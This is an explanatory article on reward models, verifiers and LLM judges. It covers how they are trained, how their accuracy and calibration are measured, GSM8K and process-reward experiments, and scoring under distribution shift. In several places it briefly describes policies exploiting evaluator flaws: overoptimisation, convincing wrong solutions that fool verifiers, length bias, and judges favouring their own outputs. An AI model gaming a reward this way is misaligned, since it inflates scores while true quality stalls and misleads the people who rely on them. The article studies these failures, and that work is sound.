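# How reward models and other learned evaluators learn from generated outputs, and where their judgment drifts

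## What a learned evaluator is, and how its accuracy is measured

A learned evaluator is a trained model that scores, ranks or classifies the output of a model called the generator, which in most current work is a large language model. In reinforcement learning, where training makes rewarded answers more likely, the evaluator can supply the reward, and engineers then call the generator the policy. In best-of-N sampling, a finished system generates several answers to the same question and returns the one the evaluator scores highest. Evaluators also filter machine-written training data, and they compare models when human grading would be too slow or expensive.

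A short program can check some outputs by comparing a number with an answer key or running code against tests. For outputs it can't check, such as a condolence letter or an answer to a question with no answer key, developers train a learned evaluator. They collect outputs, label them ("correct", "harmful", "better than that one") and train a model to predict the labels. Language models wrote most of those outputs, so what the evaluator learns about quality depends on which models wrote them. It then has to score text from a different source, such as a newer model or the same model after another month of training. This difference between the outputs an evaluator trained on and the outputs it has to judge is called a distribution shift.

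The following example illustrates the four main kinds of evaluator. Someone asks a chat assistant how much paint they need for a room that measures 4 by 5 metres, with walls 2.5 metres high. A litre covers 10 square metres. The assistant gives two answers. Answer A adds up the areas of the four walls, gets 45 square metres and recommends 4.5 litres. Answer B multiplies 4 by 5, gets the floor area of 20 square metres, and recommends 2 litres in a warm and confident tone.

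A reward model gives each answer a single number, perhaps 1.7 for A and 0.7 for B. A verifier estimates the probability that a solution is correct, perhaps 0.9 for A and 0.1 for B, or it checks the solution step by step and marks where it fails, which in B is the multiplication. A judge is a language model that receives a question about the answers, such as which is more helpful, and gives a verdict, with or without writing out its reasoning first. A classifier sorts text into categories, for example by whether it contains dangerous instructions or whether a machine wrote it.

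These kinds overlap. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) treats "reward model" and "verifier" as near synonyms and classifies the models by other properties. An outcome model scores a whole solution, while a process model scores each step. A discriminative model returns only a number, while a generative one writes a critique from which software extracts the number. A pointwise model scores one answer at a time, while a pairwise model reads two and picks one. These properties combine freely, so a verifier that writes out its reasoning and ends with the word "Correct" is also built like a judge.

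### Two senses of "recognise"

An evaluator that ranks answer A above answer B may be responding to the geometry or to something else. Perhaps the answers in its training data that listed the walls one by one came from a strong model, whose answers were mostly right, and the evaluator is responding to that model's style. Recognising a good output is a different ability from recognising its source, and an evaluator can learn either from a sample of labelled text.

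Suppose a training set holds 500 correct solutions, all written by model S, and 500 wrong ones, all written by model W. An evaluator that learns only to tell the two models' writing apart will score 100% on new solutions drawn the same way, but it will also accept every wrong solution by S. The test can't reveal this flaw because recognizing the author and judging correctness give different results only when the same model writes both correct and wrong solutions.

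Real training sets show the same pattern in milder form, and an evaluator that responds to authorship in them is not necessarily malfunctioning. If S is right nine times in ten and W four times in ten, then the style of S is evidence of correctness within that sample. It stops being evidence when S starts to fail, or when W learns to write like S. For some classifiers, such as detectors of machine-written text, identifying authorship is the whole task. Researchers use the term self-recognition for a judge's ability to tell its own outputs from those of other authors, without implying self-awareness. This ability is relevant to self-preference, the tendency of a judge to rate its own outputs above others. The training losses do not require an evaluator to distinguish the two senses.

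### Training on pairs

A rater can often say which of two answers is better without being able to put a number on either, so much of the training data for reward models consists of pairs. The usual way to get single scores out of pairs is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It ties the probability that answer A beats answer B to the difference between their scores r:

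P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

The sigmoid function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give 0.5. A difference of 1, as between the two paint answers, gives 0.73, and a difference of 2 gives 0.88. The training loss for one pair is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the answer the rater chose. The loss on the paint pair is 0.31 if the rater chose A and 1.31 if the rater chose B. Training adjusts the network to lower the average loss over all pairs, which widens the score gap between chosen and rejected answers wherever the labels agree with one another.

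The formula uses only the difference between the two scores. Adding 10 to both paint scores leaves the difference at 1, the probability at 0.73 and the loss unchanged. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Helping or Herding?* that one can add to every score a constant C(x) that depends on the prompt x, and the new reward model will fit the data exactly as well as the old one. Scores can therefore be compared only within a prompt. A score of 1.7 for a paint answer and 0.4 for a condolence letter does not show that the paint answer is better. This was a problem for Eisenstein and colleagues because they wanted to combine several reward models, for instance by taking the median of their scores, and the median is meaningless if each model has its own constant for a prompt. They fixed the constant by adding a small penalty to the loss that pulls the sum of the two scores in each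 pair towards zero.

For the same reason, a single score is not a probability. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) notes that systems that need a confidence estimate, such as safety gates, therefore require an extra step, fitted on labelled outputs, to convert scores into probabilities.

The restriction to one prompt comes from how people collect comparisons. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) notes that the theory does not require both answers in a pair to respond to the same prompt. It argues that comparisons across prompts can improve the labels, because answers to different prompts differ more in quality on average, so raters make fewer mistakes. The argument depends on the assumption that scores follow a bell-shaped distribution. Raters would also have to make odd judgments, such as whether advice on paint is better than a letter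 of condolence. But where such comparisons exist, they put the scores for different prompts on a common scale.

Because the model gives each answer a single number, it can't represent circular preferences, though a group of raters sometimes prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. It also has no outcome for a tie, so at best it gives two equally good answers a 0.5 probability each of being preferred.

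### Training on single outputs

When each output has its own label, training usually minimises log loss, also called cross-entropy. The evaluator returns a probability D that the label is 1. The loss is −log D if the label is 1 and −log(1 − D) if it is 0. Confident mistakes produce a large loss. For example, D = 0.99 on an output with label 0 gives a loss of 4.6, while D = 0.5 gives 0.69 whatever the label.

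One can work out exactly what the best possible classifier does under this loss. Let two sources contribute equally many texts, and let p1(x) and p0(x) be the probabilities with which they produce a particular text x. The average loss at x is then proportional to −p1 log D − p0 log(1 − D). Setting the derivative to zero gives p1/D = p0/(1 − D), and hence

D(x) = p1(x) / (p1(x) + p0(x))

This result is the first proposition in *Generative Adversarial Networks* (2014), which introduced a method for training a generator against a classifier that separates the generator's outputs from real data. The classifier returns nearly 1 when source 1 is much more likely to have produced the sample, nearly 0 when source 0 is, and one half when both are equally likely. *Learning in Implicit Generative Models* (2016) uses Bayes' rule to show that the label's probability and the ratio p1/p0 can each be calculated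 from the other, so estimating one also estimates the other.

The formula applies to any two sources, such as correct and incorrect solutions, harmful and harmless messages, or model S and model W. It also applies to any feature that separates them. If the phrase "let us go through this wall by wall" occurs in 3% of the correct solutions and 1% of the wrong ones, a classifier with no other clue minimizes its loss by returning 0.75 when the phrase appears. The loss has no term for relevance, so length, formatting and favourite words count as evidence in the same way as valid arithmetic. The classifier drops a cue only if the cue fails to separate the sources or other cues make it redundant.

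The loss does not constrain the classifier's output on texts that neither source ever produced. According to the proof in *Generative Adversarial Networks*, the best classifier need not have a defined value for such texts. A real network still returns a number for them, but that number comes from the architecture, the pretraining and chance.

Eisenstein and colleagues show how much a reward model can depend on chance. They pretrained five copies of the same language model that differed only in the random seed, then fine-tuned each copy five times on the same preference data, again with different seeds. The 25 reward models performed almost identically on new pairs from the training distribution. At 770 million parameters, their accuracy on a summarisation task was 69.3%, with a standard deviation of 0.7 points. Yet when two models with different pretraining seeds each picked the best of 16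 new summaries, they picked different ones more than half the time. That figure alone overstates the problem, since several of the 16 summaries may be about equally good. The scores are stronger evidence. Summaries that one reward model ranked highest received markedly lower scores from models with another pretraining seed, and the disagreement grew once a policy had trained against one of the models. The preference data had not determined how to score such text, so the scores varied from model to model.

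If source 1 contributes a share π of the texts instead of half, the classifier that minimizes log loss becomes πp1 / (πp1 + (1 − π)p0), so its probabilities depend on the proportion of each source in the training set.

### Where labels and outputs come from

Labels come from people, automatic answer checks, other models, and the evaluator itself, and one project may use several of these sources. For *RewardBench 2*, a test set for reward models, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) had two language models label factual answers independently and kept only the cases where both agreed. They ran small programs to check instructions such as "answer without the letter u". For mathematics, they took a majority vote over sampled answers and then checked every item by hand.

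An evaluator's typical errors depend on its origin. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) collected error rates from 58 studies of automatic rewards. In one of those studies, at least 99% of the answers that rule-based checkers accepted in mathematics were correct, but the checkers recognised on average only 86% to 93% of the correct answers, and between 35% and 58% on general science questions. An audit of 226,000 rejected responses found that 38.5% were correct, most often written in a different notation, format or language. Language models are more prone to accepting wrong answers. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, a language model used as a verifier accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones, while a rule-based checker accepted no wrong answers and rejected 10.4% of correct ones. Human labels also contain errors. Gupta and Joshi cite an estimate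 that about 20% of the labels in PRM800K, a large set of human judgments on single solution steps, are wrong.

An evaluator trained on such labels learns to predict them, including their errors. Random errors mostly average out, but the evaluator can learn systematic ones. For example, if a checker rejects every answer written as a fraction, a classifier trained on its labels can reduce its log loss by predicting those rejections. The same problem occurs when a model labels its own training data, because the labels repeat the model's existing mistakes, and these are less likely to be discovered.

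The outputs can come from the current generator (on-policy outputs), earlier versions of it, or different models. On-policy outputs match what the evaluator will have to judge until further training changes the generator. Outputs from many models cover more ground, but if some of those models are better than others, the evaluator can use authorship as a cue. Most commonly, the outputs don't match the generator's even at the start. In the dialogue experiments of Eisenstein and colleagues, the preference data contained replies from another company's 52-billion-parameter model, while the policy that the reward model had to guide was a small version of Google's PaLM 2.

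The source of the responses also matters in test data. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) advise in *Balanced Accuracy* that a labelled test set for judges should contain responses from several models, because otherwise it cannot reveal biases towards or against any one of them. Malik and colleagues used completions from 20 models and some that people wrote.

### Measures of accuracy

The simplest measure for a reward model or a pairwise judge is pairwise accuracy, the share of labelled pairs in which the evaluator ranks the better answer first. Guessing yields 50%. Malik and colleagues made the test harder by setting one good answer against three bad ones, which lowers the guessing rate to 25%. With this format and new prompts, reward models scored about 20 points lower on average than on the benchmark's predecessor. Accuracy depends heavily on which answers are compared, and it doesn't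 measure how far apart their scores are. A reward model could rank every pair correctly and still score "red" far above "green" as a colour of the rainbow, though both are right. For questions with many right answers, Malik and colleagues therefore also check that the gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the spread among the right ones.

A judge that reads two answers in sequence may favour one because of its position. To detect this, researchers present each pair in both orders and count it as correct only if the judge picks the better answer both times. A judge that always chooses the first answer gets 50% on ordinary accuracy, if the order is random, and 0% on this consistent accuracy. A judge that picks at random gets 50% on ordinary accuracy but 25% on consistent accuracy, so the two measures can't be compared directly. Eisenstein and colleagues ran their judge eight times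 in each order and took the majority, which cancels a preference for position but doesn't measure it. Neither procedure detects a judge that consistently prefers longer answers or answers it wrote itself.

Two basic rates describe an evaluator that accepts or rejects single outputs. The true-positive rate is the share of correct outputs that it accepts, and the false-positive rate is the share of wrong outputs that it accepts. The first is calculated only over correct outputs and the second only over wrong ones, so a change in the mix of correct and wrong outputs does not by itself alter either rate. Plain accuracy and precision (the share of accepted outputs that are correct) do change with the mix.

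Collot and colleagues give an example in which two judges had to flag safety violations among 1,000 responses, of which 83 were violations. Judge A flagged 76% of the violations (its true-positive rate) and 15% of the harmless responses (its false-positive rate). Judge B flagged 57% and 8%. B has the higher plain accuracy, 90% to 85%, but a judge that never flags anything would score higher still, because 917 of the responses are harmless. Collot and colleagues recommend balanced accuracy, the average of the true-positive rate and the share of harmless responses left unflagged, on which A scores 0.81 and B 0.75. They show that it ranks judges in the same order as Youden's J, which is the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate. Their argument is sound for comparing how often different models misbehave, but balanced accuracy weighs both kinds of error equally, which does not suit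 every purpose. Gupta and Joshi report that in code generation experiments where an evaluator supplied the rewards, false positives did more damage than false negatives at the same J.

Both rates also depend on a threshold. A strict evaluator accepts few outputs, so it accepts few wrong ones. The AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, avoids choosing a threshold by covering all of them. It equals the probability that a randomly drawn correct output scores higher than a randomly drawn wrong one, with ties counted as half, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. Like the two rates, it does not depend on the mix of correct and wrong outputs. But it uses only the order of the scores. Halving every score leaves it unchanged, so it cannot show whether a score of 0.9 means a 90% chance of being correct. It also averages over thresholds that nobody would use, whereas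 best-of-N sampling from a large pool depends mainly on the top of the score range. And for a Bradley-Terry reward model, a single AUROC over many prompts compares scores from different prompts, which have no common zero, as shown above.

All these measures concern discrimination, which is how well an evaluator separates good outputs from bad ones, whatever scale its scores use. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match observed frequencies. If an evaluator is well calibrated, about 80% of the outputs it scores 0.8 are correct. The usual summary is expected calibration error. To compute it, one sorts the outputs into bins by stated probability (0 to 0.1, 0.1 to 0.2 and so on), takes the absolute difference between the average stated probability and the share of correct outputs in each bin, and averages these differences, weighting each bin by its number of outputs. The result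 depends on where the bin boundaries lie, and errors in opposite directions within a bin cancel. A more serious problem is that an evaluator that returns 0.5 for everything has zero calibration error whenever half of the outputs are correct, even though it can't separate good outputs from bad ones.

The Brier score avoids that problem. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 for correct and 0 for wrong. The evaluator that always returns 0.5 gets 0.25, and a perfect one gets 0. Good discrimination and good calibration both lower the score, so the score alone doesn't show which of them has worsened.

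Gupta and Joshi observe that almost every error rate in the literature is measured on a fixed set of outputs, while an evaluator in use faces a generator whose outputs change. No choice of formula removes this limitation. In reinforcement learning, the outputs shift towards whatever scores well, and if they shift far enough, the score rises while true quality stalls or falls, which researchers call overoptimisation. Liu and colleagues therefore warn that a reward model's accuracy on a benchmark may not match the benefit of using it for selection or training.

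### When only the success rate changes

Even a change in the generator that looks harmless can make a good evaluator's probabilities inaccurate. Suppose an evaluator accepts 90% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones. If half of a generator's answers are correct, about 82% of the answers the evaluator accepts will be correct. If only a fifth of the generator's answers are correct, that figure falls to about 53%.

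| Share of all answers | First generator | Second generator |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and accepted | 45% | 18% |
| Wrong and accepted | 10% | 16% |
| Correct and rejected | 5% | 2% |
| Wrong and rejected | 40% | 64% |
| Correct among those accepted | 82% | 53% |

The evaluator discriminates equally well in both columns, with the same true- and false-positive rates by assumption and a balanced accuracy of 0.85. But an accepted answer has an 82% chance of being correct if it came from the first generator, and only slightly more than a 50% chance if it came from the second. A team that fitted the evaluator's confidences on the first generator would assign 0.82 to every accepted answer and 0.11 to every rejected one. The expected calibration error would then be zero on the first generator and about 0.15 on the second.

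The problem barely affects the Brier score, which rises from 0.126 to 0.137, because the second generator's answers are mostly wrong and therefore easier to judge, which offsets most of the damage. With refitted confidences, the score would have been 0.104. The evaluator's errors also distort measured success rates. It accepts 55% of the first generator's answers and 34% of the second's, a difference of 21 points when the true difference is 30. The ratio of the measured difference to the true one, 0.7, is Youden's J, and Collot and colleagues derive the general rule from the same arithmetic.

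Bayes' rule separates the evaluator's contribution from the generator's. Acceptance multiplies the odds that an answer is correct by 0.9/0.2, or 4.5. The first generator's odds rise from 1 to 1 to 4.5 to 1, a probability of 82%. The second generator's odds rise from 1 to 4 to 1.125 to 1, a probability of 53%. If the factor stays at 4.5 for a new generator, we can calculate this probability from the generator's success rate, which we can estimate with a modest labelled sample.

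The factor by which a verifier's acceptance multiplies the odds that a solution is correct often depends on which model wrote the solution. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) had 15 language models solve problems and then had each model verify the solutions of all 15. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong solutions by Llama-3.1-8B, a weak solver, but only 17% of those by Qwen3-32B, a strong one, so its false-positive rate rose from 32% to 83%. The likely reason, which the paper supports with an analysis of the solutions, is that weak models contradict themselves within a solution, while strong models carry an early mistake through a consistent argument. Even if the verifier accepts every correct solution, a false-positive rate of 83% means that acceptance multiplies the odds by only about 1.2. For a generator that is right 80% of the time, this would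 raise the chance of a correct answer from 80% to 83%.

The false-positive rate also varies among one generator's mistakes. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) models this variation, with special attention to mistakes that the generator tends to make and the verifier nearly always passes. The average rate doesn't show whether such mistakes exist. Suppose a verifier accepts half of all wrong answers. If each wrong answer had an independent 50% chance of passing each check, ten checks in a row would let through about one in a thousand. If instead half of the wrong answers always pass and the other half never do, ten checks would still let through half of them, the same as a single check.

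## Verifiers trained on a solver's own answers: the GSM8K experiment and step-level labels

Training a verifier on a solver's mistakes can help it catch them. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) did this at OpenAI in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, and later work on math verifiers builds on their procedure. They had contractors write GSM8K, a set of 8,500 school word problems that take two to eight steps of basic arithmetic, and kept 1,000 for testing. The solvers were GPT-3 models, mainly one with 6 billion parameters (6B) and one with 175 billion.

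Cobbe and colleagues first fine-tuned a model on the training problems and their written solutions for two epochs (two passes through the data). This solver then wrote 100 solutions to each of the 7,500 training problems, about 750,000 in all. The researchers labelled each solution 1 if its final answer was right and 0 if it was not, regardless of its steps. They trained a second model, the verifier, to predict these labels, then used it to pick the highest-scoring of 100 new solutions to each test problem, a method called best-of-N sampling.

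With the full training set, the 6B solver and its verifier slightly outperformed the fine-tuned 175B model, which had no verifier. Adding the verifier therefore helped about as much as making the model thirty times larger, although the smaller system has to write and score 100 solutions per problem while the larger one writes only one. With few training problems, the verifier did not help. Cobbe and colleagues think that it then overfits to the right answers of the training problems before it learns anything general about correct reasoning.

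The verifier started as a copy of the fine-tuned solver, which worked slightly better than starting from the original GPT-3 model. Cobbe and colleagues suspect that familiarity with the solver's way of writing helps the verifier score its solutions. They also found that a large solver with a small verifier did much better than a small solver with a large verifier, and took this as a sign that the verifier may often rely on "relatively coarse heuristics" to separate a particular solver's good solutions from its bad ones. That is plausible, but a larger solver also writes more correct solutions to choose from, so the comparison doesn't establish how the verifier judges them.

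The solver has to stop training early. Cobbe and colleagues trained a 6B solver for 100 epochs and tracked how often a single answer was right and how often at least one of 100 answers was. Single-answer accuracy improved almost throughout, but the chance of finding a right answer among 100 peaked within the first few epochs and then fell, because the solver grew overconfident and its attempts covered fewer approaches. A verifier needs varied solutions to learn from, and at test time it can select a right solution only if the solver has produced one. They therefore trained the solver for only two epochs.

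### What a final-answer label teaches

A GSM8K-style problem might read, "A bus ticket costs 2 euros, and a coffee costs 3 euros. Ana buys 2 tickets and a coffee. How much does she spend?" The solver's 100 attempts at this problem might fall into three groups.

| Attempts | Reasoning | Answer | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | Price times number of tickets: 2 × 2 = 4, then 4 + 3 = 7 | 7 | 1 |
| 25 | Price plus number of tickets: 2 + 2 = 4, then 4 + 3 = 7 | 7 | 1 |
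| 15 | Price times number of tickets: 2 × 2 = 4, then 4 + 3 = 8 | 8 | 0 |

Adding a price to a number of tickets makes no sense, but those 25 attempts reach 7 and count as correct. On this problem alone, a verifier minimises its loss by scoring them near 1. But if Ana buys 5 tickets in another problem, the same mistake gives 5 + 2 + 3 = 10 instead of 13, and the label is 0. As long as the mistake rarely leads to the right answer, most of its labels in the training set are 0, and the verifier can learn to score it low even where it happens to work. Cobbe and colleagues show a hand-picked case in which their verifier gave a low score to a solution with faulty reasoning and the right answer.

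Whether a verifier learns to recognize sound reasoning from final-answer labels therefore depends on how often faulty reasoning ends in a right answer. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measured this for 12 open models from the Qwen and Llama families. Experts with doctoral-level knowledge of mathematics looked for the first mistake in each of 3,400 solutions. Among solutions with the right final answer, the share containing a mistake was 3.5% for GSM8K, 18.8% for the competition problems in MATH, 32.2% for OlympiadBench and 51.8% for Omni-MATH, the hardest of the four. A label of 1 on an Omni-MATH solution from these models was therefore about as likely to mark flawed reasoning as sound reasoning. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so these shares may not hold for newer ones.

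Mistakes that the solver never makes are missing from the training data. For example, none of the 100 attempts assumes that Ana buys a coffee with each ticket, which would give 2 × (2 + 3) = 10. If the solver never misreads a problem this way, the training data has no such solution with label 0, and the verifier can score one only by its similarity to other examples. The score may well be high, because the arithmetic is correct and the steps are tidy, and both usually go with label 1. This matters when someone uses the verifier on a different solver, especially a stronger one, but it can also matter when the solver stays the same.

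Cobbe and colleagues found that the 6B system improved as they raised the number of candidates per test problem to 400, then got worse beyond that. They attribute the decline to solutions that happen to fool the verifier. Suppose the solver makes a certain convincing mistake once in 1,000 attempts. The mistake has about a 10% chance of appearing in 100 attempts and about a 96% chance in 3,200. Since the system returns the solution with the highest score, one convincing wrong solution can displace hundreds of correct ones. Taking a majority vote on the final answer among the highest-scored solutions makes that less likely. The best results came from voting among roughly the top 30 solutions when there were 3,200 candidates, and among the top three to five when there were 100.

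*Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2026) defines the generation-verification gap as the share of problems with a right answer among the candidates, minus the share for which the selection method returns one. More candidates can only raise the first share, while the second soon levels off under simple methods such as majority voting. In the experiments, success rates of individual reward models and judges differed by up to 37.5 percentage points on the same task, so combining many of them works much better when each is weighted by its accuracy. Weights learned from plentiful labelled data gained up to 11.2 points over a plain average, and most of the paper is about estimating such weights with very few labels.

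### Labels from continuations

A final-answer label doesn't show where a wrong solution went wrong. People can mark each step, as they did for PRM800K, but this is slow and expensive. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, found a way to do it without them. To label a step, they cut the solution off after that step and had a model, the completer, finish it N times. The soft label is the share of these continuations that reach the right answer:

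soft label = (continuations that reach the right answer) / N

The hard label is 1 if at least one continuation reaches the right answer and 0 if none does.

Suppose an attempt at the bus problem begins with "2 tickets cost 2 × 2 = 5 euros". Of eight continuations, five add the coffee and answer 8, while three correct the error and reach the correct answer, 7. The soft label is 3/8 and the hard label is 1, although the step is wrong. If the first step is instead "price plus number of tickets, 2 + 2 = 4", the reasoning is wrong, but all eight continuations can add 3 and answer 7, making both labels 1.

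The verifier of Cobbe and colleagues returned a score after every token (a word or piece of a word). In training, every token in a solution was labelled by whether the final answer was correct, so the score partway through a solution estimated the chance that the solver would finish correctly from there. Wang and colleagues later estimated this chance by sampling. Two models, with 7 and 13 billion parameters, each wrote 15 solutions per training problem. A completer model with 7 billion parameters then continued each solution eight times from every step, which produced about 440,000 labelled solutions to GSM8K and MATH problems.

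To check the labels, Wang and colleagues annotated 160 GSM8K steps by hand. With a 70B completer and N = 4, the hard labels were right for 86% of the steps, but their accuracy fell when N increased, because a single continuation that reaches the right answer is enough to label a step correct. If each continuation has a 10% chance of recovering from a wrong step, the chance that the step is labeled correct is 34% for N = 4, 57% for N = 8 and 81% for N = 16.

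When DeepSeek-67B wrote 256 solutions per problem, a verifier trained on these step labels picked a correct one for 47.0% of the MATH test problems, compared with 45.3% for a verifier trained on final answers and 45.4% for majority voting. It also beat a verifier trained on the human labels of PRM800K. Wang and colleagues attribute this partly to their dataset being four times as large, and partly to its solutions coming from models similar to the ones under test, whereas GPT-4 wrote the solutions in PRM800K.

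The step verifier lost its advantage over majority voting on MATH when the solver improved. With a Mistral-7B solver, the verifier reached 37.3% and voting 35.1%. Wang and colleagues then trained the solver by reinforcement learning, using the step scores as the reward, and repeated the comparison. Voting reached 42.3% and the verifier 41.1%, though the verifier stayed a point ahead on GSM8K. They suspect that the original verifier was no longer good enough for the stronger solver.

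### Correct steps and recoverable steps

Liu and colleagues distinguish between a step's correctness and its value, which is the chance of reaching the right answer from that point. Value depends on the model that finishes the solution, called the completer. In an Olympiad problem, a correct step may leave work so hard that the completer succeeds only 10% of the time, and the completer may also recover from a wrong step 10% of the time. With eight continuations, each step has a 43% chance of getting a hard label of 0, and the soft labels of both average 0.1. More continuations would not distinguish the steps, because they have the same value. A stronger completer might succeed every time from the correct step, which would change the label even though the step is the same. Zheng and colleagues therefore expect such labels to transfer poorly to solutions by other models.

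Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, tested how much the confusion matters. They are part of Alibaba's Qwen team, which also built ProcessBench. They labelled the steps in 860,000 solutions by Qwen mathematics models twice, once using eight continuations per step and once using the verdicts of Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a general model. They then trained one verifier on each set of labels, one on the data of Wang and colleagues, and one on PRM800K.

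In ProcessBench, a verifier must identify the first wrong step or declare the solution free of mistakes. Its F1 score is the harmonic mean of the share of flawed solutions in which the verifier finds the first mistake and the share of flawless solutions that it passes. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower number, so a verifier that accepts everything scores 0. The table gives the average F1 over all four problem sets, the two shares for Omni-MATH, and the result of picking the best of eight solutions on seven other test sets.

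| Source of step labels | Training samples | ProcessBench F1 | Omni-MATH: first mistakes found | Omni-MATH: flawless solutions passed | Best of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuations, Wang and colleagues | 440,000 | 28.9 | 4.0% | 95.0% | 64.3% |
| Continuations, Zhang and colleagues | 860,000 | 40.1 | 12.1% | 54.4% | 65.9% |
| Judge model, same solutions | 860,000 | 46.5 | 22.3% | 95.4% | 65.3% |
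| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 56.5 | 29.8% | 86.3% | 64.9% |

The two middle rows are the fairest comparison because only the labels differ, and the judge's labels raise F1 by 6.4 points. The human labels in PRM800K did better still with less than a third of the data. But PRM800K also contains different solutions, so the further improvement may not come entirely from the labels.

Continuation labels worked best on easy problems. On the GSM8K part of ProcessBench, the verifier trained on the Qwen team's continuations scored 74.0, compared with 68.2 for the one trained on human labels and 60.9 for the one trained on the judge's labels. On these problems, the model writing the continuations can usually finish a correct solution, and solutions that reach the right answer rarely contain a mistake. On Omni-MATH, the same verifier rejected almost half of the flawless solutions, as one would expect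 if many correct steps in its training data had been labeled 0 because no continuation from them reached the right answer.

When the four verifiers had to pick the best of eight solutions, the one trained on Zhang and colleagues' continuation labels ranked first and the one trained on human labels ranked third. This test scores only final answers, so a verifier can do well by predicting the final answer even if it misjudges the steps. Wang and colleagues had compared their labels with PRM800K in the same way, which may be why they reached the opposite conclusion about human labels. None of the four verifiers beat majority voting, which scored 66.2%. At least one of the eight candidates had the right answer for 74.7% of the problems, so the best verifier left a generation-verification gap of 8.8 points.

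Zhang and colleagues found further signs that many step verifiers mainly predict outcomes. Verifiers trained on continuations selected solutions better when they used only the last step's score than when they multiplied the scores of all steps. Four public step verifiers gave their lowest score to the final step, which usually contains the answer, in more than 40% of the selected solutions. The clearest evidence comes from ProcessBench solutions with a right answer but a flawed step. A Qwen verifier trained on Wang and colleagues' data found the mistake in 3.8% of them, while one trained on PRM800K found it in 38.2%.

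Zhang and colleagues combined the two automatic methods to train their own verifiers. They kept a solution only if the continuations and the judge agreed on where the first mistake was. In a trial on the 860,000 solutions, about 40% passed this filter, and a verifier trained on those did about as well on ProcessBench as one trained on all of the judge's labels. The models they released using this filter scored 73.5 (7 billion parameters) and 78.3 (72 billion) on ProcessBench. The larger model also beat majority voting in the best-of-8 test, 69.3% to 66.2%. It found 58.1% of the mistakes in solutions that had flawed steps but reached the right answer.

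### Step verification in 2025 and 2026

The 72B Qwen verifier scored 78.3 on ProcessBench, well above GPT-4o (61.9), which was only prompted for the task. It scored below o1-mini (87.9), an OpenAI model trained to reason at length before answering. The verifier started from a Qwen model and was trained on solutions that Qwen models wrote. By Zheng and colleagues' counts, Qwen models also wrote more than two thirds of the test solutions, so the test conditions were close to those of training.

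*Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) proposes a different training method that does better than the Qwen verifier on the MATH part of ProcessBench, but the Qwen verifier still has the best overall result among the trained step verifiers in the paper's comparison. A verifier trained on pseudo-labels, automatic substitutes for step annotations, got a very low F1. The paper concludes that real step annotations remain particularly important for locating mistakes.

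The ranking of verifiers changes on harder problems. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses 80 problems from recent Olympiads and similar competitions, most of which require a proof or another open-ended answer. It keeps 200 solutions, with 1,860 steps in total, written by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. Mathematicians spent more than 500 hours marking the steps. They counted a step as wrong if it depended on an earlier mistake or relied on a claim without enough justification. Of the 29 verifiers tested, GPT-5 was the best at finding the first mistake, with an F1 of 69.7. The 72B Qwen verifier scored 37.3, down from 78.3 on ProcessBench, and Llama-3.3-70B, a general model, scored 2.5, down from 58.0.

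Stronger solvers are only one possible cause of these drops, since the problems are also harder and the marking is stricter. A verifier that has learned to look for false statements could miss a true statement that lacks a proof. In one case, a solution proved an equation for a single input and then claimed that it holds in general, and an open 36B model accepted the step. Accepting wrong steps is the dominant error in the results. From the best verifier to the worst in Pandit and colleagues' ranking, the share of correct steps accepted rises towards 100%, while the share of wrong steps caught falls towards zero. Even Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the better verifiers, caught fewer mistakes in its own solutions than in those of the other two models.

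How a verifier works through a solution also affects its score. When Pandit and colleagues had GPT-5 label every step and then took the first one labelled wrong, its F1 rose from 69.7 to 75.7, though several weaker models did worse this way. More reasoning also helped. When labelling every step, the open model gpt-oss-120B scored 61.5 at its lowest reasoning setting and 74.6 at its highest. But a majority vote over as many as 16 quick judgments by the smaller gpt-oss-20B did hardly better than one quick judgment, as one would expect if the model makes the same mistakes each time.

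## Reward models whose generator changes during training

Reinforcement learning changes the generator on purpose, so the reward model soon has to score text that differs from its training data. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI studied this with summaries of Reddit posts. They first fine-tuned GPT-3-style models on summaries that Reddit users had written of their own posts. Paid labelers then compared 64,832 pairs of summaries, some written by Reddit users and some by the fine-tuned models and later policies. The reward model and the policy both started as copies of a fine-tuned model. The reward model was given a new output layer and trained on the comparisons with the Bradley-Terry loss.

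People preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter policy trained with this method to those of the Reddit users 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger that had only been fine-tuned. Part of the advantage came from length, since the trained policies wrote longer summaries. Correcting for length lowered the preference by about 5 percentage points.

The 6.7B reward model had learned to judge content to a considerable extent. When the researchers swapped the roles of the people in a summary, the model scored the original higher about 97% of the time. When labelers made small improvements to a summary, the model scored the improved version higher 83% of the time, and other people preferred it 84% of the time. But when the improvements shortened the summary, the model scored the improved version higher less than two thirds of the time, while people preferred it about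 three quarters of the time. The model had learned to treat length as a sign of quality, which a policy can exploit.

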